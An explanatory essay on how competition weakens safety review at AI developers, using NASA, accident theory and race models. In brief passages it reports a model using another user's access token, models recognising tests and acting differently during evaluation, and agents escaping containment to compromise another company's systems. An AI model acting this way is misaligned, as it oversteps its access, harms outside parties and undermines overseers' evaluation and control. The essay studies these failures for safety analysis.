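# How competitive pressure weakens safety review in AI development

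## What safety review gates are and how they can weaken

A safety review gate is a point in a project where work must stop until a person or system has examined it and allowed it to continue. Space agencies put gates between designing a spacecraft and building it. Software companies put small ones before most code changes. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general AI models, have been building their own since about 2023. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities and for signs that it might act against its users, let some outsiders examine it, and decide which safeguards it needs.

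Gates take time, and schedules, budgets and rivals all put pressure on a project to finish. This is called production pressure. Under it, a gate can gradually become less able to find faults or stop work, whether or not it still exists on paper. This loss, called erosion, is hard to study because each step may have had a good reason, and because some checks find nothing and should be removed. Knowing a gate's catch rate, the share of real faults it finds, would settle most arguments. Organisations seldom know it, since they can count the faults they caught but not the ones they missed.

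### The four parts of a gate

A working gate has a criterion, a reviewer, time to examine the work, and the power to stop it. NASA documents all four in detail. Its *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023) covers the independent boards that examine a spaceflight project at set points in its life. A project must meet entrance criteria before a review can begin, and success criteria to pass it. NASA screens board members for conflicts of interest and tries to keep the same core group throughout. The project must hand over its data on an agreed timeline. Reviews then feed into key decision points, which *Chapter 3* of a NASA handbook defines as the events where a decision authority judges whether the project is ready for its next phase. The authority can decide go, no-go, or go with "liens", which are conditions the project must clear within an agreed time.

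NASA gives the board an advisory role and leaves the decision to senior managers, so the board cannot stop anything itself. This arrangement works only if the managers hear what the board found and are willing to act on it.

A gate fails if it loses any one of its four parts. Without a usable criterion, reviewers never reach a point where they must refuse, however long they look. A reviewer who depends on the project's success has a reason not to look hard. A review can also come too early or end too soon. DAU's *Technical Reviews and Audits*, guidance for American defence programmes, advises managers to hold a review when the knowledge it requires should exist. A review scheduled around a launch date may happen before there is much to examine. And if nobody can stop the work, reviewers can only report what they find.

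### Six routes of erosion

The list below gives one example for each route. The two about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the risk report Anthropic published that August. The other four are invented.

- Less time: testers who had three weeks with one model get three days with the next.
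- A looser criterion: Anthropic used to apply its threshold for novel weapons to AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, and now applies it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.
- Proceduralised review, in which people complete and record a review without really examining anything: an engineer approves a two-thousand-line code change in one minute.
- Delegated review, in which the party under review, or someone who answers to it, does the reviewing: Anthropic left the vetting of contractors who could use its models to the vendors that hired them.
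- Automated review, in which software or an AI model makes a decision that a person used to make: a model approves code changes that an engineer used to read.
- New work that nobody brings under the gate: a company tests every model it sells and none of the models that only its own staff use.

Some of these changes do no harm. An automated review can catch more problems than the tired person it replaced, and a criterion may have been wrong to begin with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a change that is hard to judge. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and the release decision.) In one trial, people with doctorates used the model to help write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. A low count would mean the model was dangerous.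 Anthropic had earlier treated an average below 4.5 as an important signal. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, arguing that this better represents the bottlenecks people meet in physical work. Groups using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds, so the change did not affect that result. But a later model can now come much closer to a flawless protocol before the trial counts as a warning.

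### Open decisions, small decisions and gaps

Equally weak gates can have different histories. Someone may have openly decided to drop a check. A series of small decisions may have weakened the gate to a degree that nobody chose. Or the check may never have covered the work in question.

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework openly, so outsiders know when the change happened, who pressed for it and why. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each capability level requires. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Version 3.0 replaced that framework in February 2026. The person who led the drafting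 defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, including the "unwinding of some of the old requirements", and wrote "I take significant responsibility for this change."

The combined effect of small decisions is harder to see. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its policy's versions, and some entries loosen a requirement slightly. In 2024 the company finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush. In May 2025 it amended a footnote so that a security standard no longer had to cover some kinds of insider. In May 2026 it revised the novel-weapons threshold. Other entries strengthen the policy. In March 2025 the company added a capability threshold, and in April 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in its governance, request outside review of its risk reports.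 The log therefore does not establish that the policy has eroded, but it illustrates why erosion is hard to notice, since a reader who compares each version only with the previous one will see just minor edits. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalisation of deviance" describes a related process, in which people come to accept a departure from a standard because nothing has yet gone wrong.

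The clearest gap in coverage, and the one behind The Next Web's headline, involved Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's conversations and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received nothing that might have exposed the problem.

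Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the damage seems to have been small. But Anthropic had rated the danger in its February risk report without considering these platforms, and it has since raised its rating for that period from "very low" to "low".

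These histories leave different traces. An open decision usually leaves a document with a name on it, and small decisions leave many documents, none of them alarming. A gap may leave no record until somebody lists all the work that a check should cover and looks for what it missed. Some cases fit more than one of these categories. Anthropic has an internal model, "Model 2", that appears to be more powerful than its top public model and that it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web adds that Model 2 has not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. If a company ties its tests to release, a model that it never releases will not trigger them. This is a gap in coverage, but the company knew about it and disclosed it.

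Anthropic comes up often in this subject partly because it publishes so much about its own lapses. The Next Web found no comparable disclosures from Anthropic's rivals, but that does not show that their review gates are stronger.

### The gates at a frontier AI developer

Code review is the most frequent safety review gate. A second engineer, or increasingly a program, reads a change before it becomes part of the company's software. This matters for safety because the same software trains the models, tests them and guards them against theft. In 2024, Anthropic listed mandatory review of production code among its planned protections for model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The review workload has grown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's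 codebase.

The next step is testing the model itself. Capability tests measure whether it could, for example, help someone build a weapon or automate AI research. Alignment tests measure how it tends to behave, including whether it deceives users or sabotages work. In external testing, people outside the company test the model, usually before release. The results go to whoever must sign off under the safety framework.

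The newest gate is a review before internal use. Staff often work with a model for weeks before its public release, and it can do damage during those weeks. Anthropic gave its employees early versions of Opus 4.6 during late training. In one incident, the model needed to log in to a code-hosting service, found an access token that it recognized as another user's, and used it. An older Claude model was monitoring about 10% of the new model's actions in the company's coding tool, but this kind of monitoring detects problems after they happen and does not block any actions. For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic arranged a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, the first time it had done so. Anthropic's later post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of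 its AI agents.

### The release of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By the company's own account, the decision went through these steps:

1. Staff tested several versions of the model during training, some with the safety training removed, and counted the highest score that any version achieved.
2. Three teams, covering biology, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, wrote up their findings in a capabilities report.
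3. A separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report.
4. The report and the critique went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety framework, and to the CEO. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results.
5. The officer and the CEO chose the AI Safety Level, a numbered package of safeguards. They settled on level 3, and the model went out.

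On paper this gate has all its parts, including a built-in critic, which many reviews lack, but its criterion was the weakest part. One threshold was whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so those tests could no longer settle the question. METR, a group that independently evaluates AI models, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic then based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

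Eleven of the 16 thought such a replacement unlikely even with three months of further tooling, three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic followed up with those last five, several of whom had given seemingly inconsistent answers. It found that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it then summarised the result as 0 of 16. The follow-up was reasonable, but Anthropic mentions no similar conversation with the eleven whose answers favoured release. It did call the case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

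Outside testers had little time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version over three working days and found no sabotage of safety research. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week for its biology tests. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, received versions on 24 and 26 January, but the model commented on being tested so often that the results meant little. Better experiments would have taken significant time, and Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic acknowledged time pressure inside the company as well. None of the outside testers had a vote. The officer and the CEO had the power to stop, and a CEO also bears the commercial cost of stopping.

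Anthropic had also promised a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, and published it on 10 February, after the launch. This resembles what NASA calls a lien, which lets a project go ahead on the condition that it resolves an open issue soon. That is sensible as long as somebody would withdraw the model if the condition failed. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was correct but described the process behind it as "breaking down".

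### Why look at other industries

AI developers' safety review gates are only a few years old, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the developers. In spaceflight, aviation and medicine, investigators have examined records and questioned witnesses after failures, and researchers have compared thousands of inspections under different workloads. People in those fields also check other people's work under deadline pressure, which is the part of the problem most likely to apply to AI development.

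Safety standards in AI are young and change quickly. NASA's review board handbook went from Revision B in 2016 to Revision C in 2023, whereas Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was the ninth version in under three years. Models are also released in quick succession, and thezvi pointed out that Opus 4.6 came two months after its predecessor. That gives reviewers little time to learn from one round before the next begins.

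The faults are also hard to see. A cracked weld looks the same whether or not an inspector is present, but a model that can recognize a test may behave differently during one. When the UK institute showed Opus 4.6 pairs of conversations, one from a test and one from real use, the model picked out the test 80% of the time. Late in its evaluations of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. Findings about tired or hurried reviewers therefore probably transfer to AI better than figures for how many faults a review catches.

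## Theories of how organisations lose their own checks

Researchers who study accidents have several theories of how a check can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. Most are based on disasters in spaceflight, shipping, industry and the military. The researchers describe similar events but disagree about the cause, and therefore about what would help.

### Calculation or habit

The simplest explanation is that managers knowingly trade safety for profit. Sociologists call such a manager an "amoral calculator", someone who breaks a rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, argues that the evidence for this picture is thin. It fits some famous cases. Ford executives, for example, compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with the cost of the deaths they expected if they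 didn't. But researchers have rarely been able to observe such decisions directly. The criminologist Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

Vaughan built the theory of normalisation of deviance by reconstructing almost ten years of NASA decisions about the space shuttle's booster rockets, from an archive of more than 200,000 documents. The boosters repeatedly came back damaged, and NASA kept flying until the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Vaughan found a cycle:

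1. Engineers find damage that nobody predicted, and treat it as a raised risk.
2. They trace it to some local cause, fix that, and use tests and calculations to show that the boosters can tolerate such damage.
3. They reclassify the damage as an acceptable risk and recommend flying.
4. The next flights come back safely, often with no damage at all.
5. When new damage appears, the engineers judge it against what they have already accepted. The original prediction, which was no damage, has dropped out of the comparison.

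Every step looked like sound engineering, and each one increased the damage NASA would accept. Vaughan found that the managers had followed NASA's rules, and she concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct".

Two conditions kept the cycle going. Vaughan calls the first the "culture of production". NASA's engineers had absorbed concern for cost and schedule along with respect for data and procedure, so carrying on seemed the professional thing to do. Money mattered because it shaped which options people thought reasonable before they made any calculation. The second was "structural secrecy", in which the ordinary division of labour keeps information from people who could act on it, even though nobody is hiding anything. NASA's pre-launch review included aggressive critics whose only job was to find flaws. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the critics depended on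 the engineers' own analysis, so they could challenge only what the engineers presented. Anthropic's internal critics would have the same problem if they saw only what the testing teams chose to write up.

The two explanations imply different remedies. Heavier fines may deter a manager who knows that a decision is wrong, but they do little to deter people who believe they are following the rules.

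### Pressure towards a boundary nobody can see

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tries to explain how a whole system of companies, managers and workers moves towards an accident. He pictures work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The business fails financially beyond the first, the workload becomes more than people will accept beyond the second, and people lose control of the process beyond the third, after which an accident can follow.

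Inside this space people have some freedom in how they do their jobs, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Managers steadily push these variations towards lower cost, and workers push them towards less effort. Both pressures move work away from the first two boundaries and towards the accident boundary. People notice a budget overrun or a fourteen-hour day immediately, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they have crossed it.

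Backup protections hide a gradual loss of safety. If a plant has four layers of defence and somebody weakens one, nothing happens, because the other three still hold. Rasmussen therefore expects layered defences to decay over time wherever cost pressure dominates. The safety of one department's work also depends on what the others have done to their own layers. A frontier AI developer would be in this position if its testers shortened an evaluation because they expected monitoring to catch any problem, while the monitoring team covered less traffic because the model had passed its evaluation.

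Rasmussen's main example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business had separately made decisions about cargo loads, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each was trying to be efficient, and none could see how the decisions combined. In such a system, normal variation in one person's work can set off an accident. If that slip had been prevented, another would probably have set off an accident later.

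Rasmussen is sceptical of two common remedies. If engineers add a safety margin, people tend to adapt until they have used it up. Campaigns for a better safety culture counter cost pressure, but only while they continue. Rasmussen prefers showing people where the boundary is and letting them practise working near it. This may also save money, since people can safely work closer to a boundary they can see. AI developers would find this advice hard to follow when a model outgrows the tests meant to show how close it is to a threshold, as Opus 4.6 largely did.

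### Shortcuts that usually work

In 1994, American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, explained the incident through "practical drift", which the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* describes how this happens. Headquarters writes fixed, general rules, but tasks vary from place to place. People find that they cannot do the job if they follow every rule, so they develop workarounds, which become normal practice. The written procedure still looks the same to everyone else. Trouble comes when groups that have drifted in different ways suddenly have to rely on one another, and each assumes that the others are following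 the written procedure.

*The ETTO Principle*, a set of lecture slides by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2013), describes an "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off". Time that people spend preparing and checking is time they cannot spend doing the work, so nobody can maximise both efficiency and thoroughness. People manage with rules of thumb such as "looks fine", "normally OK, no need to check", "will be checked by someone else" and "has been checked by someone else". The last two together can make two successive reviews ineffective, because each reviewer relies on the other to check.

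The time savings can be large. Hollnagel gives the example of air traffic controllers at Frankfurt who shortened a standard radio message from about 4.7 seconds to 3. With 50 arrivals an hour and about 14 messages for each, saving one second per message frees more than eleven minutes an hour. An airport that has come to depend on those minutes cannot simply order its controllers to go back to the full wording.

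Hollnagel regards such trade-offs as normal and necessary, and says that making one "is never wrong in itself". Full compliance may be impossible. According to one slide, emergency surgery on a broken hip involves about 75 guidelines and policies. A hospital that responds to a mistake by adding another gives its staff one more reason to take shortcuts.

### Invisible successes and visible paperwork

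A safety review can also lose support because it works. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, asked why methods for improving a company's operations succeed dramatically in a few firms and fail in most. They concluded that the result depended on how a new programme interacted with the organisation's physical, economic, social and psychological structures, and had little to do with which method the firm chose.

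Their title describes the difficulty that matters most for safety reviews, which is that people get little credit for preventing failures. When a reviewer catches a fault early, no failure follows, so to a manager the project looks the same as one that never had a fault. An engineer who repairs a failure has visible work to show. Timing makes this bias worse, because a manager who cuts prevention saves staff time this week, while the resulting failures come later and may look like somebody else's doing.

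Paperwork is much easier to show than safety itself. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check whether an organisation has a system of controls without examining the work itself. The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", whatever people do in the name of safety, from "the safety of work", how well the organisation prevents harm. Safety work, including proceduralised review, can satisfy managers, customers and regulators whether or not it prevents anything, so it can survive without being useful.

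Vaughan shows that paperwork can also do harm. After NASA contracted out more of its work, many of its engineers had to oversee contractors and spent more time on forms and less on the hardware. Rules for sharing information widely gave people so much to read that they left much of it unread. Following every procedure also reassured the engineers that their risk assessments were correct.

### Money, culture or attention

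These explanations overlap, with Vaughan giving a role to money and Rasmussen to effort, but they differ on what would happen if competition eased. If profit were the whole cause, a developer with no rivals would maintain its safety reviews. On Rasmussen's account, the cost pressure would weaken but the tendency to reduce effort would remain. Vaughan's account suggests that an organisation would keep its loosened standards, because people continue to cite a precedent after the pressure that led to it has gone. Hollnagel would expect shortcuts wherever time is limited. The Black Hawk case involved no commercial rivalry, so competition seems unnecessary for checks to erode, although it can plausibly make them erode faster.

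For each explanation, the table gives an observation that would favour it over the others. Most are inferred from the theory rather than proposed by its author as tests.

| Explanation | Main driver | What it leads one to expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amoral calculator | Profit | People conceal what they did, and larger penalties change their behaviour |
| Vaughan | Culture and precedent | People record each step openly and cite earlier approvals to justify the next |
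| Rasmussen | Cost and effort | Several separate defences weaken together, and people use up any added margin |
| Snook | Local practice | The written procedure stays the same, and failures occur where groups meet |
| Hollnagel | Limited time and attention | Shortcuts are about as common before successes as before failures |
| Repenning and Sterman | Credit for visible results | Managers cut prevention after a long run without failures |
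| Power; Rae and Provan | The need to show compliance | Records multiply while the catch rate stays flat or falls |

Anthropic's public log of small policy changes looks most like Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, since the company explained each step openly. The missing classifiers on its contractor platforms do not fit that pattern, because normalisation requires someone to notice a departure from the standard and accept it, and reviewers there had nothing to notice. Structural secrecy is a more likely explanation, as is the assumption that someone else had checked.

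### The hindsight objection

Most of these theories come from working backwards from disasters. Rasmussen's evidence that organisations migrate towards accidents, for example, includes court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Studying disasters can show how often checks eroded before an accident, but not how often they eroded in organisations that had no accident. Suppose that 90% of organisations that had a major accident had first let their checks erode. That would be alarming if only 10% of accident-free organisations had done the same, but if 90% of those had too, erosion would not help predict which organisations would have an accident.

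Rasmussen writes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that researchers have repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions even in nuclear power plants. An investigator can therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule after an accident. Hollnagel points out that people rarely investigate successes, and retells a 1931 case of a saw operator who lost a thumb while pushing a board with his fingers instead of the push stick provided. He had worked that way about twenty times a day for three months, or more than 1,500 times, without injury. The investigator saw a violation followed by an accident, but anyone watching on an earlier day would have thought he was just working quickly.

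The claim that an organisation is drifting towards disaster can also be unfalsifiable, because each year without an accident can count as more drift. No outcome can prove it wrong unless the person making it also says how fast the organisation is drifting or how often drift ends in an accident.

Defenders of the theories have some good replies. Vaughan relied heavily on documents that NASA and its contractors wrote before the accident, so hindsight could not have shaped them. They are strong evidence that the engineers had redefined the risk at the time, although they cannot show how often such redefinition ends in disaster. Vaughan's book came out in 1996. Seven years later NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and the official investigators saw much the same pattern. That comes closer to a successful prediction, but it was not an independent test, because Vaughan wrote chapter 8 of their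 report. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), Vaughan traces how the theory reached policymakers through analogy, conversation, networks and professional standing.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* tested Rasmussen's model with a computer simulation, which produced the drift he described in a variety of scenarios. This shows that his assumptions are enough to generate drift, but it doesn't show whether real organisations satisfy them.

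The broadest support comes from Nejc Sedlar and three colleagues, who in 2023 reviewed 33 studies of normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) report in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the review found consistent evidence in all five industries, which suggests the theory applies beyond NASA. But Sedlar and colleagues describe their review as qualitative, and its subject is how researchers have applied the concept. Researchers who set out to apply a concept are likely to find examples of it. Their studies can show that the process is recognisable in many places, but they do not compare accident rates between organisations where deviance became normal and those where it did not.

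The objection therefore weakens the claim that erosion leads to disaster more than the claim that erosion happens. An organisation can test for erosion without waiting for an accident by planting known faults in the work and counting how many its reviewers find this year and next.

### The argument applied to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that the organisations building AI may be structurally predisposed to drift towards failure, however capable or well-behaved their models are. They take four mechanisms from the earlier literature and look for each in AI development. Their central claim, which follows from Vaughan's, is that a company can complete all its safety processes and still drift, because the drift happens through those processes.

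The first mechanism is production pressure. They say it has shifted the burden of proof, so that people who want to delay a release must overcome those who want speed. This may well be true, but the works they cite are mainly theoretical, including a mathematical model of an AI race and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They cite no records of how a developer decided on a release.

The next problem is false assurance from past success: each model that a company releases without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next. The example given is OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's systems. The incident shows that containment failed, but it does not by itself show that anyone had grown complacent after earlier successes.

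Those who see structural secrecy in AI companies point out that safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives, and that several safety researchers have publicly left companies they accused of putting products ahead of safety. These departures are stronger evidence of disagreement than of information failing to reach leaders, who may have heard the warnings and decided against them.

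Barkett and colleagues think the fourth mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, is perhaps the most advanced. Developers write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and enforce the results. But the paper also describes AI governance as "embryonic". Much of what it calls erosion is better described as a gap, because strong outside oversight never existed.

The paper's historical cases do not all support the same mechanism either. Besides Challenger, they include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. According to the paper, the people who approved the Challenger launch sincerely believed it was safe, whereas Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and the company's culture overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. The Boeing case, as described, is much closer to the amoral calculator theory.

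Barkett and colleagues caution that "consistency is not proof" of normalisation. Researchers' departures, revised safety policies and models that behave worse in use than in tests are all consistent with it, but they would also be consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether policy revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves. They chose their cases because the records were unusually complete, and say that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure.

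They also concede that people in AI safety are far more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness will not prevent drift while the structures that cause it remain, though they admit that this is "easier to assert than to verify". Vaughan's history gives this argument some support. NASA designed its pre-launch review to bring together information from every part of the organisation before a flight, but its critics still did not see how much booster damage the engineers had come to accept.

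## What race models and simple probability predict

The theories above mostly come from studying past accidents. Economists and philosophers have also built race models, in which they specify what rival developers want and know, then calculate how much safety each would choose. These models show when competition gives a developer a reason to cut safety. Simple probability shows how long a developer could keep releasing AI models after weakening its reviews before anyone noticed.

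### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a short model that later researchers have extended and disputed. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model describes them with five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability. Chance sets it between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
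- µ therefore measures how widely teams can differ in capability.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. A team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own if e is 0, and no more than a disaster if e is 1.

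Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally cautious rival is worth se, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at total safety if that formula exceeds 1.

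The table applies their formulas with µ set to 2, so a capability advantage can add up to 2 to a team's score, twice as much as dropping every precaution. The last three columns give the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
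| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity e, so at full enmity a leader that is 0.1 ahead keeps a safety level of only 0.1. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams are careful. A reckless team then wins only if every team is weak. This is less likely with more teams, so extra teams can reduce the danger if µ is large. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

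These results depend on the assumptions that every precaution slows a team down and that finishing first matters a great deal. If careful testing also improved the product, or if finishing second were nearly as good as finishing first, teams would gain less by cutting tests. The percentages depend on an arbitrary scale, so only the direction of the effects could apply to real companies.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural support for that direction. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and people also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. However, they were playing a game and had no colleagues, customers or regulators to answer to.

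### When markets and liability reward caution

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all affiliated with OpenAI, considered how customers, courts and regulators affect safety. They argue that markets reward safety when companies and buyers both know how safe a product is, buyers prefer safer products, and companies care about their long-term reputation. Liability strengthens this incentive if injured people can recover their losses and the company can afford to pay. Drug makers, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason they don't race to the bottom is that law and markets have raised the minimum safety standard.

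The usual incentives to make products safe are probably weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, and even its developers struggle to predict how it will fail. Many of the harms fall on people who never bought the product. A catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer can pay, so a company may give too little weight to losses it could not cover. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and companies can move to another country to avoid them.

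Where outside incentives are too weak, a company's best choice may depend on what it expects from its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gets 4 if both it and its rival are careful, 0 if it alone is careful, 3 if it alone cuts corners, and 2 if both do. Let p be the company's estimate of the probability that its rival will be careful. Being careful is the better choice if 4p exceeds 3p + 2(1 − p), which happens when p is above two-thirds. If a fine takes 1 away from the payoff for cutting corners, p needs to exceed only one-third. Askell and colleagues also note that being first is not always an advantage, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Where that is true, companies have less reason to race.

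Competition can increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model and several competing companies that build products on it. The product companies pay for accidents such as toxic output or bad advice, so safety work lowers their costs relative to their rivals'. They generally spend more on it than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. Frontier AI developers are usually in the supplier's position. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so it gives no reason to expect competition to protect the reviews meant to catch rare, severe faults.

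### Adding luck, budgets and time to react

In the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a leader is more likely to win but can still lose. The more luck matters, the less a team gains by cutting a precaution, and the safer the race becomes. Luck also changes the effect of information, so that public information makes the race safer than private information does, except when a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

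Emery-Xu and colleagues then make safety depend on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. This makes the race more dangerous, because each team still bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but has less influence over the outcome. This version is probably closer to AI development, since a company in second place can also release a dangerous model.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Giving each firm more to spend always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer if there are few enough firms. In that case, limiting firms' computing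 power could make AGI less safe.

When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race to build AGI even though each expects it to do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

In all three models, companies make a single decision. In practice, they can watch one another and react. This became a pressing issue in September 2026, when Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development and several rival leaders voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Their firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing what researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate. If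 the leading firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

The outcome depends on the size of that risk. Let g be the speed at which the threshold rises, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown at the threshold.
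- If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, they may either race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

When g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead.

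Hidden progress can make cooperation harder here, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse about knowledge because their model does not let firms react. But more transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that cannot restart after stopping and are unsure whether their rival is rational. Faster detection reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore make an early stop impossible to sustain, until detection becomes faster still.

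### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Companies that cut safety review under competitive pressure may not quickly discover that they have cut too much, because escaped faults can still be rare. In an invented example, each release has a 2% chance of containing a severe fault, and three independent gates each catch 80% of such faults. All three gates miss a fault 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and multiplying by 2% gives one escaped fault in every 6,250 releases. If the company removes two gates, faults escape 25 times as often, but still only once in 250 releases.

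Even with only one working gate, though, the company would have a 92% chance of making 20 releases in a row without incident. With three, the chance would be 99.7%. A clean record is therefore only 1.08 times as likely with three working gates as with one. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would go from 50% to 52% confidence that the company had three.

It would take about 600 clean releases, or a century at six releases a year, to favour the full set over the single gate by a factor of ten. One escaped fault among the 20 releases would favour the single gate by a factor of about 23, so most of the evidence comes from the accident.

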